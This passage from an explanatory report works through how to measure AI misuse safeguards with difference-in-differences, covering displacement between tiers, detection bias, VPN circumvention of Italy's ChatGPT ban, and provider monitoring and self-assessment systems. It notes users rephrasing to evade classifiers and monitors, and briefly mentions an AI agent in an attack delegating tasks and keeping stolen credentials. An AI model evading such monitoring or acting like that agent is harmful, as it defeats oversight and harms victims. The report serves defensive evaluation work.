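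The actual error was an overestimate of $1,827. If the surprises are set equal, the formula predicts an overestimate of about $3,700 to $4,800, which is far too large. If they differ as they did in the earlier period, it predicts about $1,650 to $2,760. The method got the direction of the bias right, but the size it predicted depended on an assumption that could not be checked with the data.

Adjusting for age, education, marital status and ethnicity halved the starting gap to $6,113. It also lowered the DiD estimate to $2,436, removing about two-thirds of the error.

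The Medicaid reanalysis has no experiment to check it against. Adjusting for county characteristics such as poverty and unemployment lowered the population-weighted estimate from 2.6 deaths prevented per 100,000 adults to 2.1, which was not statistically significant. It shrank the starting gap much more, from 53.7 deaths to 3.5. A martingale deviation of −0.1 would therefore bias the unadjusted estimate by 5.4 deaths, about twice the estimate itself, but the adjusted estimate by only 0.35.

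Only the difference in surprises remains. Ghanem and colleagues argue that it may be close to zero for mortality, since states can hardly foresee disease outbreaks or extreme weather a year ahead. AI companies can foresee more, because they monitor forums where people trade tricks, and they know when they will release a more capable model.

### Restricting a tier after a spike

A safeguard that does nothing can look effective if the company introduces it at the right moment. Take a separate case in which one tier averages 40 harmful uses per million, jumps to 60, and is then restricted by its provider. The other tier stays at its usual 20. Half of any deviation from a tier's own average normally fades by the next period, so the restricted tier would have dropped to 50 without help. If the safeguard has no effect, then

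DiD = (50 − 60) − (20 − 20) = −10

This is regression to the mean. A longer follow-up makes the false effect look larger. After another period the rate is 45 and the DiD estimate is −15, and it eventually approaches −20. If the analyst measures the change from the tier's usual rate of 40 instead of from the spike, the estimates are +10, then +5, and then approach zero.

The bias formula also gives −10 here, but only if ρ is 0.75, because the gap between the tiers would have shrunk from 40 to 30. Half of the starting gap is a spike and the other half is a permanent difference. An analyst who noticed that spikes fade by half and set ρ to 0.5 would get −20 and overcorrect.

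Economists ran into this problem when studying training programmes. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2023), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, recall a 1978 study by Orley Ashenfelter, who found that people's earnings typically fell in the year before they joined a programme. The US Department of Labor had instructions to enrol the unemployed, so the programmes took people at a low point, and many of them would have recovered without the training.

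In Marx and colleagues' simplest model, a yes/no outcome determines who receives the intervention. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 accounts misuse its product in the pre-period, and the company restricts exactly those 100 with a safeguard that has no effect. In the post-period, 55 of the 100 offend again and 45 of the other 900 offend for the first time. The total number of offenders is unchanged, but the restricted group has gone from 100% to 55% and the unrestricted group from 0% to 5%, so DiD is −45 − 5 = −50 percentage points. Marx and colleagues prove that parallel trends holds under such a rule only if no account's behaviour would have changed.

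They also describe an estimator that works here. If the overall rate of misuse would have stayed constant without the safeguard, the analyst can divide the change in the overall rate by the share of accounts that the company restricted. The overall rate was 10% in both periods, so the estimate is zero, which is correct. But the assumption fails if a new model or a popular trick changes misuse across the whole product, so it is hard to defend beyond a short period.

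A company can select on past outcomes without a written rule. Marx and colleagues also model decision-makers who learn over time. A company might run a tier without a safeguard for three months to find out how serious misuse is, and restrict it only if the results are bad. Its decision then depends on past misuse, and parallel trends generally fails. If the company instead restricts a tier because a trial showed that the classifier works, parallel trends can still hold, as long as the company learned nothing from the trial about where misuse was heading.

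When selection on past outcomes seems likely, Marx and colleagues suggest calculating a range for the effect. In their job-training setting, they assume that without training the trainees would have had worse outcomes than other people but a more favourable trend. For misuse, the directions reverse. Without the safeguard, the restricted tier would still have had at least as much misuse as the unrestricted tier, but its misuse would have fallen at least as much. In the running example, this puts the counterfactual between 16 and 56 harmful uses per million. The observed rate was 36, so the effect lies between +20, the after-only estimate, and −20, the DiD estimate. These assumptions can't establish that the safeguard reduced misuse, but they imply that any reduction was no larger than 20 per million.

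### When matching helps and when it adds bias

The usual remedy for selection is to compare similar users. For product tiers, an analyst might match users on account age, country, payment method and the share of their conversations about programming. These characteristics, called covariates, should be measured before the safeguard is introduced, because the safeguard could change them. Matching helps mainly by narrowing the starting gap between the groups, as in the job-training and Medicaid data.

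Vetting can make suitable matches impossible to find. The Cyber Verification Program excludes the Free plan, so no verified user matches an anonymous free user on the characteristics that matter most. Team plans partly solve this problem, because Defense Access on those plans gives the looser safeguards to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work. These users may resemble ordinary business users more closely than the security staff do.

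Parallel trends can fail even among users who are well matched on covariates, if a covariate interacts with a hidden trait. Suppose the analyst matches users on programming skill, but skilled users in the restricted tier are more likely to have criminal intentions. If a more capable model then lets people with both skill and criminal intentions do more harm, misuse rises faster in the restricted tier, even among users with the same skill. Ghanem and colleagues show that parallel trends generally fails among users with the same covariates when a hidden trait multiplies the influence of a covariate and that influence changes over time.

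To address regression to the mean, the analyst can match restricted users with unrestricted users whose misuse was as high in the pre-period, then compare the two groups' later misuse. Whether this works depends on why the restricted users' rate was high.

The table extends the spike example. In the pre-period, the restricted tier is at 60 and the unrestricted tier averages 20. Half of any deviation from a user's usual rate fades by the post-period. The safeguard again does nothing, so the correct answer is always zero. The matched users from the unrestricted tier are those who happened to be at 60. Their usual rate is 20, so they fall to 40.

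| Restricted tier's usual rate | Its rate in the post-period | DiD | Matching on past misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (all of the excess is a spike) | 40 | −20 | 0 |
| 40 (half of it is a spike) | 50 | −10 | +10 |
| 60 (none of it is a spike) | 60 | 0 | +20 |

If the whole excess is temporary, matching gives the right answer and DiD exaggerates the benefit. But if the restricted tier always has a rate of 60, DiD is right and matching adds bias, because it picks unrestricted users when their rates are unusually high. Those rates then return to normal, which makes a useless safeguard look harmful.

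Regression can make a similar correction without matched pairs. DiD subtracts the whole starting gap from the final gap, whereas a regression that controls for past misuse subtracts only the share of the starting gap expected to persist given past misuse. The two methods give the same estimate only if that share is 1, as under the martingale condition. In the running example, a share of 0.9 gives an estimate of 20 − 0.9 × 40 = −16.

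Matching on past misuse is therefore appropriate when the company sorted accounts by recent misuse and nothing else that predicts future misuse. Matching also requires overlap, and the company that restricted all 100 offending accounts left no unrestricted offenders to match them with. When users sorted themselves by stable traits, such as occupation, DiD without this matching is the better choice.

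Most product tiers probably reflect both kinds of selection, as in the middle row of the table, where the true effect of zero lies between the estimates of −10 and +10. Marx and colleagues cite research on when the true effect lies between the two estimates. Reporting both is sensible when the company's records do not show why one tier had more misuse, and the width of the range between them indicates how much the result depends on the reason.

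## Is the unrestricted tier truly unaffected by the safeguard?

The remedies for selection all use the unrestricted tier to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. That estimate will be poor if people blocked in one tier continue their misuse in the other, or if news of the classifier scares users of the unrestricted tier into stopping. Both changes are spillovers. Displacement is a spillover in which blocked misuse moves to another tier, product or provider, and deterrence here means any spillover that lowers misuse where the safeguard is not running.

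Researchers who use DiD often don't state their assumption that there are no spillovers. Mealli and Viviens (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, list several influential DiD papers that never mention this assumption, although their notation depends on it.

### What DiD estimates when there are spillovers

The earlier proof used U₁(off) for the unrestricted tier's post-period rate, which is correct only if the safeguard does nothing there. Now let U₁(on) be that tier's misuse rate when the company runs the safeguard in the other tier, and let U₁(off) be its rate with no safeguard anywhere. The observed rates give

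DiD = [R₁(on) − R₀(off)] − [U₁(on) − U₀(off)]

Adding and subtracting the two rates that nobody observes, R₁(off) and U₁(off), turns this into

DiD = [R₁(on) − R₁(off)] − [U₁(on) − U₁(off)] + {[R₁(off) − R₀(off)] − [U₁(off) − U₀(off)]}

The term in curly brackets is the same as before, and parallel trends makes it zero. That leaves Mealli and Viviens's result:

DiD = effect on the restricted tier − spillover on the unrestricted tier

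If the safeguard also affects misuse in the unrestricted tier, DiD can give the wrong answer even when parallel trends holds. The assumption is then about how misuse would have changed in both tiers without the safeguard, and once the safeguard starts, nobody can observe that for either tier. A DiD estimate of zero could mean that the safeguard did nothing, or that it cut misuse by the same amount in both tiers.

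Spillovers within the restricted tier are less of a problem. If one blocked user posts a workaround and others in the tier copy it, DiD still estimates the effect of restricting the whole tier, including the effect of the workaround. A pilot on 1% of accounts might show a larger reduction in misuse because so few people would be looking for a workaround.

The result applies to one of the best-known DiD studies. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states. Average employment per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, rose by 0.59 in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania. The DiD estimate was therefore 2.75, and they concluded that the higher minimum wage had increased employment. Most of that estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. Mealli and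 Viviens point out that the policy may have caused part of this fall, because some Pennsylvanians may have gone to New Jersey for the higher wages. The data are even compatible with the policy having reduced employment in both states, as long as the reduction was larger in Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger's conclusion holds if the policy changed employment more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, whether the spillover raised or lowered employment in Pennsylvania.

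### Why a larger estimate can mean a worse safeguard

Suppose the restricted tier starts at 60 harmful uses per million conversations and the unrestricted tier at 20, as in the running example, but misuse would not have changed in either tier without the classifier. Each tier has 2 million conversations. The classifier cuts the restricted tier's rate by 20, to 40.

| Spillover on the unrestricted tier | Its new rate | DiD | Net change | Harmful uses in both tiers |
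|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −20 | −20 | 160 → 120 |
| +10 (half the blocked misuse moves there) | 30 | −30 | −10 | 160 → 140 |
| +20 (all of it moves there) | 40 | −40 | 0 | 160 → 160 |
| −8 (deterrence) | 12 | −12 | −28 | 160 → 104 |

The net change is the sum of the two tiers' changes in rate. DiD subtracts the spillover, while the net change adds it, so the two measures rank the cases in opposite orders. DiD estimates the largest reduction (−40) for the safeguard that prevents nothing and the smallest (−12) for the one that prevents the most harm.

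Adding the rates works only because the tiers are the same size. In general, each tier counts in proportion to its volume:

change in harmful uses = V(R) × effect on the restricted tier + V(U) × spillover

where V(R) and V(U) are the numbers of conversations in the two tiers, in millions. Dividing by the total volume gives what Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, call the population average policy effect. They think it is arguably the figure that matters most for policy, because it covers everyone whom the policy might have touched. If the unrestricted tier had 6 million conversations and a spillover of +10, it would gain 60 harmful uses while the restricted tier lost 40. Moving the blocked misuse could not produce that many, but publicity that drew in new abusers could. DiD would still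 be −30.

The unrestricted tier's volume also determines how visible displacement is. Suppose the classifier prevents 40 harmful uses in the restricted tier and 20 of them reappear in the unrestricted one. If the unrestricted tier has 2 million conversations, its rate rises by 10 per million and DiD is −30. If it is a specialist tier with 200,000 conversations, its rate rises by 100 and DiD is −120, which can't be the effect on the restricted tier because that tier's rate started at 60. If it has 20 million conversations, its rate rises by 1 and DiD is −21, close to the true effect on the restricted tier. Total harm falls by 20 uses in all three cases. A very large unrestricted tier therefore makes a good comparison group, but displacement will be hard to detect in its misuse rate.

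### How a safeguard reaches the other tier

| Channel | What happens | Misuse in the unrestricted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | A blocked user buys a subscription or moves to the API | Rises |
| Second accounts | A blocked or banned user opens a new account in the unrestricted tier | Rises |
| Publicity | People learn which tier lacks the classifier, or decide that the company is watching everyone more closely | Rises or falls |
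| Shared models and filters | The company uses the blocked requests to retrain a model or improve a filter that serves both tiers | Falls |
| Bans | The classifier exposes an abuser, and the company bans that person from every tier | Falls |

The terms of entry affect how much the first two channels matter. Anyone with a payment card can usually switch from a free chat application to a paid plan, but vetting makes it much harder to move into the Cyber Verification Program. The company can enforce a ban across tiers only if it can recognise the same person in both, which is easier with verified identities than with email addresses.

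An analyst who is confident about the direction of the spillover can use the DiD estimate as a limit on the safeguard's effect. In the running example, where DiD is −20, the safeguard would have reduced misuse in the restricted tier by at most 20 per million if the only spillover were displacement, and by at least 20 if it were deterrence. Mealli and Viviens think it is reasonable to assume a direction when the cause of the spillover is well understood, as when herd immunity protects a drug trial's control group. If a company bans people across tiers while others switch tiers, there is spillover in both directions, and the company can't use either limit without knowing which spillover is stronger.

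They also assume that the effect on the treated group is larger in magnitude than the spillover, so that DiD at least has the right sign. This seems safe for a new mine that pollutes the air, which should harm people nearby more than people far away. It is less safe for product tiers, because a few people with accounts in both tiers might be responsible for most of the misuse in a small unrestricted tier. If banning them cut the misuse rate by 15 there and by 10 in the restricted tier, DiD would be +5, even though misuse had fallen in both.

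Mealli and Viviens also suggest dropping the comparison between groups and instead assuming a limit on how much each group's outcome would have changed without the intervention. In the running example, the misuse rate changed by −24 in the restricted tier and −4 in the unrestricted tier. If neither rate would have changed by more than 10 in either direction without the safeguard, the effect on the restricted tier is between −34 and −14, and the spillover is between −14 and +6. The spillover range includes zero, so there could have been displacement, deterrence or neither.

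### Which tier does a user belong to?

When users switch tiers, the analyst has to decide where to count them. In the running example, the unrestricted tier had 32 harmful uses in the post-period. Suppose the company's logs show that 12 of them came from accounts that were in the restricted tier until the company announced the classifier. These accounts are few enough that each group still has about 2 million conversations.

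| | By current tier | By tier before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses, restricted | 120 → 72 | 120 → 84 |
| Harmful uses, unrestricted | 40 → 32 | 40 → 20 |
| Changes per million | −24 and −4 | −18 and −10 |
| DiD | −20 | −8 |

The first method counts each displaced harmful use twice, once as a reduction in the restricted tier and once as an increase in the unrestricted tier, whose change DiD subtracts. Without the switchers, the unrestricted tier's rate would have fallen by 10 instead of 4. The effect on the restricted tier is therefore −24 − (−10) = −14, the spillover is +6, and the net change is −8. Classing users by their earlier tier counts the 12 displaced harmful uses in the tier those users came from, so DiD equals the net change and shows that the safeguard prevented 16 harmful uses rather than the 40 estimated by the first method.

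Medical researchers follow a similar rule, called intention to treat: they compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some never took it. The −8 measures how being in the restricted tier at the time of the announcement affected a person's misuse anywhere in the product. It includes abusers who escaped the classifier by leaving that tier, so it understates how well the classifier works on the requests it screens. An engineer tuning the classifier would want the −14, but a company that wants to know whether its product now does less harm should use the −8.

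The analyst should classify users by their tier before the safeguard was announced, because abusers who hear about it in advance may switch to the unrestricted tier before it starts. Classifying users by their tier at launch would treat those who switched early as unrestricted users from the beginning and wrongly count their misuse in that group.

This method doesn't correct for deterrence. People who were in the unrestricted tier all along remain in the comparison group, so the estimate is still wrong if publicity or a shared filter changes their behaviour. In the deterrence case with a spillover of −8, nobody switches, so both methods give −12.

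The method also misses new accounts, because they had no earlier tier. Suppose that 8 of the other 20 harmful uses in the unrestricted tier came from second accounts that blocked users opened after the announcement, and that no other new account misused the product. If the analyst leaves these accounts out, the unrestricted group goes from 40 harmful uses to 12, a change of −14 per million, and DiD is −18 − (−14) = −4. If the company can trace the accounts to their owners, the 8 uses count toward the restricted group, whose post-period total becomes 92. Its change is then −14 per million as well, and DiD is zero. The classifier prevented no harm overall, but a comparison by current tier still gives −20.

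A company can find some of these accounts by matching payment cards, phone numbers or devices. It should report misuse from the remaining new accounts separately instead of dropping it. Any fixed set of accounts also tends to become less active over time. If free accounts go dormant faster than paid ones, an analyst who follows only existing accounts will mistake part of that decline for an effect of the safeguard.

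If the company has no account histories, only logs of different users in each period, the analyst can adjust for the characteristics those logs record. Sant'Anna and Xu show that the usual adjusted estimators give the wrong average effect when the mix of users changes. These estimators pool the restricted tier's users from both periods, but the analyst wants the effect on the post-period's users. Suppose the classifier cuts misuse by 30 per million among hobbyists and by 10 per million among professionals, and hobbyists account for half the tier's conversations in the pre-period and a quarter in the post-period. The effect on the post-period's users is −15 per million, but if the periods are the same size, pooling gives −17.5. Pooling would cause no error if the classifier had the same effect on both kinds of user.

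Sant'Anna and Xu's estimator weights the effects by the post-period mix of users. Their test compares this estimate with the pooled estimator's, so it detects only changes in composition that alter the estimated effect. They applied the test to the study of tariff cuts and bribery in Mozambique and found no significant difference between the two estimates.

Their estimator does not remove spillovers, and it has two weaknesses when the safeguard drives people away. First, it requires every type of user to be present in both tiers in both periods, which fails if all the users of one type leave. Second, it estimates the effect only for users in the restricted tier in the post-period, so if the worst abusers have left, the estimate excludes them. Intent to misuse is also not among the user characteristics that product logs record.

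### How quickly people get around a restriction

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the ban later that month. In effect, Italians were in a restricted tier and other Europeans were in an unrestricted one. An Italian could reach the unrestricted tier with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

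In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used DiD to study Italy's ChatGPT ban, comparing users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with users in Austria and France. The sample had more than 8,000 users. Among users who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Total activity did not change significantly. They suggested that developers had lost time looking for ways around the ban.

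A year later, the same researchers replaced the paper behind that finding with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the amount of output, and less experienced developers produced slightly more without ChatGPT.

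The evidence on circumvention is the same in both versions. The researchers compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries, a method related to synthetic control. On the first working day of the ban, an index of Google searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher in Italy than the comparison implied, and it averaged 21 points higher over the working week. Tor, a network that hides a user's location, has unlisted entry points that are harder to block. The number of Italians who connected through these rose by almost 10%, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed. The data do not show how many of these people reached ChatGPT, but the timing suggests that many started looking for a way around the ban almost immediately.

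In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks and estimated that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4%. Italians who used a VPN kept access to ChatGPT but still counted as restricted, so Bonabi and colleagues expected circumvention to make their estimate too small. As a check, they looked only at the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have had a VPN, and found similar effects. However, the rise in VPN searches began on the first working day, which weakens this check.

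The two teams also disagree about whether Italians could use other chatbots during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Bonabi and colleagues checked the release dates and found that neither had launched in the EU by then.

Both teams classed developers by home country. If they had instead measured ChatGPT use by the apparent location of each connection, an Italian using a French VPN server would have counted as one user lost in Italy and one gained in France. Such VPN use would then have exaggerated the ban's effect on use instead of hiding part of it. An AI company faces the same choice with users who change tiers, and might class them by their tier before an announcement.

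### How much misuse moves elsewhere

A study of sexual deepfakes is closer to AI misuse. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for such material, shut down. Its operators said a service provider had stopped serving it.

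Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as a single intervention and looked for its effects on three other sites: 4chan and two forums they call Website A and Website B. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. For each deepfake section, they built a synthetic control (a weighted average of the same site's other pornographic sections) to estimate what would have happened without the intervention.

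| Section | Average weekly difference after the vote | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 0.167 |
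| 4chan, "Adult Requests": posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The p-values came from repeating the analysis as if each of the other sections had been the target, then ranking the results. 4chan had only ten usable sections, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from its requests section, 86% asked for deepfakes. Posters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

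The increases are good evidence that the vote and the shutdown did not suppress deepfakes on these sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also conclude that activity moved there from elsewhere, which is less certain. They did not track individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites. On Website A, posts diverged from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have been anticipating the law, or they may have been responding to a UK Online Safety Act deadline on March 16. Moving the start of the analysis to that date gave a similar average increase of 763 posts a week, so the test could not separate the two explanations. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, which makes its trend just before the vote hard to interpret.

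The size of the increase on 4chan is another reason for doubt. An extra 3,294 posts a week for 23 weeks is about 76,000 posts, while an earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes in total. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 4chan count includes short text replies. Still, one site's closure seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. Better image generators could have increased deepfake requests during those months without affecting other kinds of pornography, and the synthetic control would not have removed that trend.

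Policing researchers have the same difficulty telling displacement from a general rise. After the bombing of a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the Argentine government put police guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky used DiD to compare car thefts on 876 city blocks. They found that guards cut thefts by about 75% on the blocks where they were posted, with no appreciable effect one or two blocks away. They acknowledged that thieves might have moved elsewhere.

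Celli and colleagues reanalysed the data for the first two months. Their DiD estimate of the effect on guarded blocks in August depended on the comparison group. It was −0.035 thefts per block when they used blocks more than two blocks away, and +0.050 when they used blocks one block away. Neither estimate was statistically significant. They then used machine learning to forecast each block's thefts from its own past, which does not need an unaffected comparison group.

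| Distance from a guard | Blocks | Estimated effect per block, August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded block | 37 | −0.049 | −0.046 |
| One block | 161 | −0.035 | −0.032 |
| Two blocks | 226 | +0.064 | +0.054 |
| More than two blocks | 452 | +0.041 | +0.030 |
| All blocks | 876 | +0.029 | +0.022 |

Thefts fell near the guards and rose further away. Because the guarded blocks were only 4% of the total, the average effect across all blocks was a statistically significant increase in both months. This is the volume weighting from the formula above, applied to city blocks.

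However, displacement alone is unlikely to explain these estimates. Multiplying each August effect by the number of blocks gives about 7 fewer thefts on the guarded blocks and those next to them, but 33 more everywhere else, so thieves who moved would have had to become far more active. Celli and colleagues mention that the guards may have been taken from patrols in other places, which could explain some of the excess. Car theft may also have been rising across the city that winter. The data began only in April, so the forecasts had little history for predicting such a rise. A test on the last period before the guards arrived found little sign of error, but it could not detect a change that started in August. With DiD, the estimated average effect across all blocks was −0.011 in August and −0.008 in September, neither significant, so even the sign of the overall effect depends on the method.

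None of these studies gives a displacement rate that an AI company could apply to its own tiers. The Italian research measured programmers' output and interest in VPNs, not misuse. The other two counted posts and thefts by place, without following the people responsible. Changing tiers may be easier than finding a new forum, since it can take only a few clicks and a card payment. But a company that runs both tiers can ban someone from both, whereas nobody could ban a user from 4chan and Website A at once. People it blocks may also go to a competitor, and that displacement would not show up in the unrestricted tier's data.

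The studies do justify treating the unrestricted tier as possibly affected from the first day. A company can check this more directly than the researchers could, because it has records from both tiers. It can count the harmful uses in the unrestricted tier by accounts that the classifier blocked, before and after each account's first block. Any increase is a rough minimum for displacement, since the count misses second accounts the company can't trace and everyone who went to another provider.

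## Is misuse counted in the same way in both tiers?

Every calculation so far, including the count of harmful uses by blocked accounts, assumes that the company recognises misuse when it happens. But a company knows only about the misuse it detects. A safeguard can change both how much misuse occurs and how much of it the company detects, and a DiD estimate combines the two changes.

### Attempts, assistance and harm

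A user attempts misuse by asking the model for something harmful. The model assists misuse if it provides what the user asked for. Harm in the world follows only if the user then uses the answer, for example to empty a victim's bank account. The harmful uses in the running example are cases of assisted misuse.

A safeguard can change any one of these without changing the other two:

| What happens | Attempted misuse | Assisted misuse | Harm in the world |
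|---|---|---|---|
| An identity check puts off people whose requests the model would have refused anyway | Falls | No change | No change |
| A classifier blocks requests, and the users get the same help from another company's model | No change | Falls | No change |
| The company alerts a bank, which stops a fraud that the model helped to plan | No change | No change | Falls |

The second case is realistic, because other models are often more permissive. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report results for 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. They recommend scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back.

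Mixing up the first two outcomes can reverse a result. Suppose the restricted tier had 100 attempts per million conversations in the pre-period and the model answered 60 of them. The classifier then blocks 24 that the model would have answered, which leaves 36. If each of those 24 blocked users tries again in two new conversations and fails both times, attempts rise from 100 to 148 per million. A company that counted harmful requests would conclude that its safeguard had increased misuse by almost half.

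Criminologists have a similar problem. In *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models*, Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2023) arrange definitions of crime in layers, from all crimes down to the ones the police record. They observe that most studies using police data are really about the crimes victims know of, though researchers rarely say so. For a blocking classifier, assisted misuse is the natural main outcome, but attempts are worth reporting too because they show whether blocked users keep trying.

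### How a change in detection looks like an effect

Whichever outcome the company chooses, what it observes is

observed misuse = true misuse × detection rate + false alarms

The detection rate is the share of true misuse that the company finds. False alarms are harmless conversations that it counts as misuse.

Leave false alarms out for now. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues model police records in the same way, as the true crime rate multiplied by a recording rate, and point out that logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

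log(observed) = log(true) + log(detection)

Write D(R)₀ and D(R)₁ for the detection rate in the restricted tier before and after the safeguard starts, and D(U)₀ and D(U)₁ for the unrestricted tier. Putting the sum above into each of the four terms of a DiD in logarithms, and collecting the detection terms, gives

DiD of observed logs = DiD of true logs + {[log D(R)₁ − log D(R)₀] − [log D(U)₁ − log D(U)₀]}

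The term in curly brackets is the bias. It is the change in the log of the detection rate in one tier minus the same change in the other. The bias is zero if each tier's detection rate stays constant, even if the company finds 80% of misuse in one tier and 20% in the other. It is also zero if the detection rate doubles in both tiers.

A DiD estimate based on absolute changes can be wrong even when both tiers have the same detection rate. Suppose true misuse stays at 60 per million in the restricted tier and 20 per million in the unrestricted tier, while a better detector raises detection from 40% to 80% in both. Observed misuse rises from 24 to 48 in the restricted tier and from 8 to 16 in the unrestricted tier. The ratio of ratios is 2 / 2 = 1, which correctly indicates no effect, but the DiD estimate is 24 − 8 = +16. Even a constant detection rate of 50% in both tiers would change the running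 example's estimate from −20 to −10.

Logarithms do not help when the safeguard itself changes detection in one tier. Users who keep getting blocked learn to rephrase, and the new wording can fool the company's monitoring as well as its classifier. Suppose that this is all the safeguard achieves:

| | Pre-period | Post-period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tier: true misuse | 60 | 60 | 0 |
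| Restricted tier: detection rate | 80% | 60% | |
| Restricted tier: observed misuse | 48 | 36 | −12 |
| Unrestricted tier: true misuse | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Unrestricted tier: detection rate | 80% | 80% | |
| Unrestricted tier: observed misuse | 16 | 16 | 0 |

DiD gives a false effect of −12 per million, or a 25% reduction, the same as the running example showed under equal percentage changes. So a fall in detection from 80% to 60% would produce that whole result even if the safeguard did nothing.

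A change in detection can also hide a real reduction in misuse. If new staff start reviewing the restricted tier when the classifier goes live, and detection rises from 40% to 60% while true misuse falls from 60 to 40, the observed rate is 24 in both periods and a useful safeguard appears to have no effect. Assigning users to tiers at random would not solve the problem. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) warns that randomisation does not protect against errors in measuring the outcome, and that some treatments improve or interfere with its detection.

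### When the safeguard does the counting

A blocking classifier logs everything it blocks, so its log is a convenient source of misuse counts. But the log leaves out any misuse the classifier doesn't recognise.

Suppose the company runs the classifier silently during the pre-period, and it recognises 40 of the 60 harmful uses per million. After the launch it blocks everything it recognises, so the number of harmful requests that it recognises and the model still answers drops from 40 to 0, an apparent reduction of 100%. This logged count is 0 whether nobody tries again and true misuse falls from 60 to 20, or all 40 users rephrase until they get an answer and true misuse stays at 60.

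Counting blocks as misuse is also misleading, because it makes the safeguard appear to increase misuse. The classifier never blocks anything in the unrestricted tier and starts blocking in the restricted tier only at launch, so blocks rise from 0 to 40 in the restricted tier and stay at 0 in the unrestricted tier.

The number of blocks also depends on where the company sets the classifier's threshold. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin means more blocks even if users' requests stay the same.

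### Customers whose conversations the provider does not keep

Detection can also differ because one tier is barely monitored. Many business customers want zero data retention, under which the provider's systems check each request and then discard it. These checks miss attacks spread over several requests that look harmless individually. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

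Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic released as a public beta in November 2026, is meant to close this gap. Customers keep their conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across requests. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case" without prompts or responses for the customer's security team. No Anthropic employee can review the conversations. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud company operates the monitoring.

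According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the new controls do not change how the model behaves. They do change how much misuse is detected, which can bias a comparison of tiers. Suppose an analyst uses zero-retention customers as the unrestricted tier, and the new monitoring doubles detection there from 20% to 40%. True misuse stays at 20 per million, so the observed rate rises from 4 to 8. The observed rate in the restricted tier stays at 48. The DiD estimate is 0 − 4 = −4 per million, and on the percentage scale a safeguard with no effect seems to have halved misuse.

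Anthropic also changed its retention rules on June 9, 2026, when it began requiring organisations with zero retention to accept 30 days of data storage if they wanted to use Fable 5. Consumer plans were unaffected because the company already kept those conversations. In September it again offered eligible organisations zero retention on Fable until the new system was ready. A bank could therefore have had three kinds of monitoring in six months, while the consumer tier had one. An analyst would have to exclude such customers or restrict the study to dates between the changes.

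OpenAI has tested a similar system. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes "Private Safety Processing", which sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or responses. OpenAI could count these signals by tier, but could not read the conversations to check how many were right.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

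*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that Anthropic had been using since June. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. Because the request and the refusal are recorded separately, the same records can be used to count both attempted and assisted misuse.

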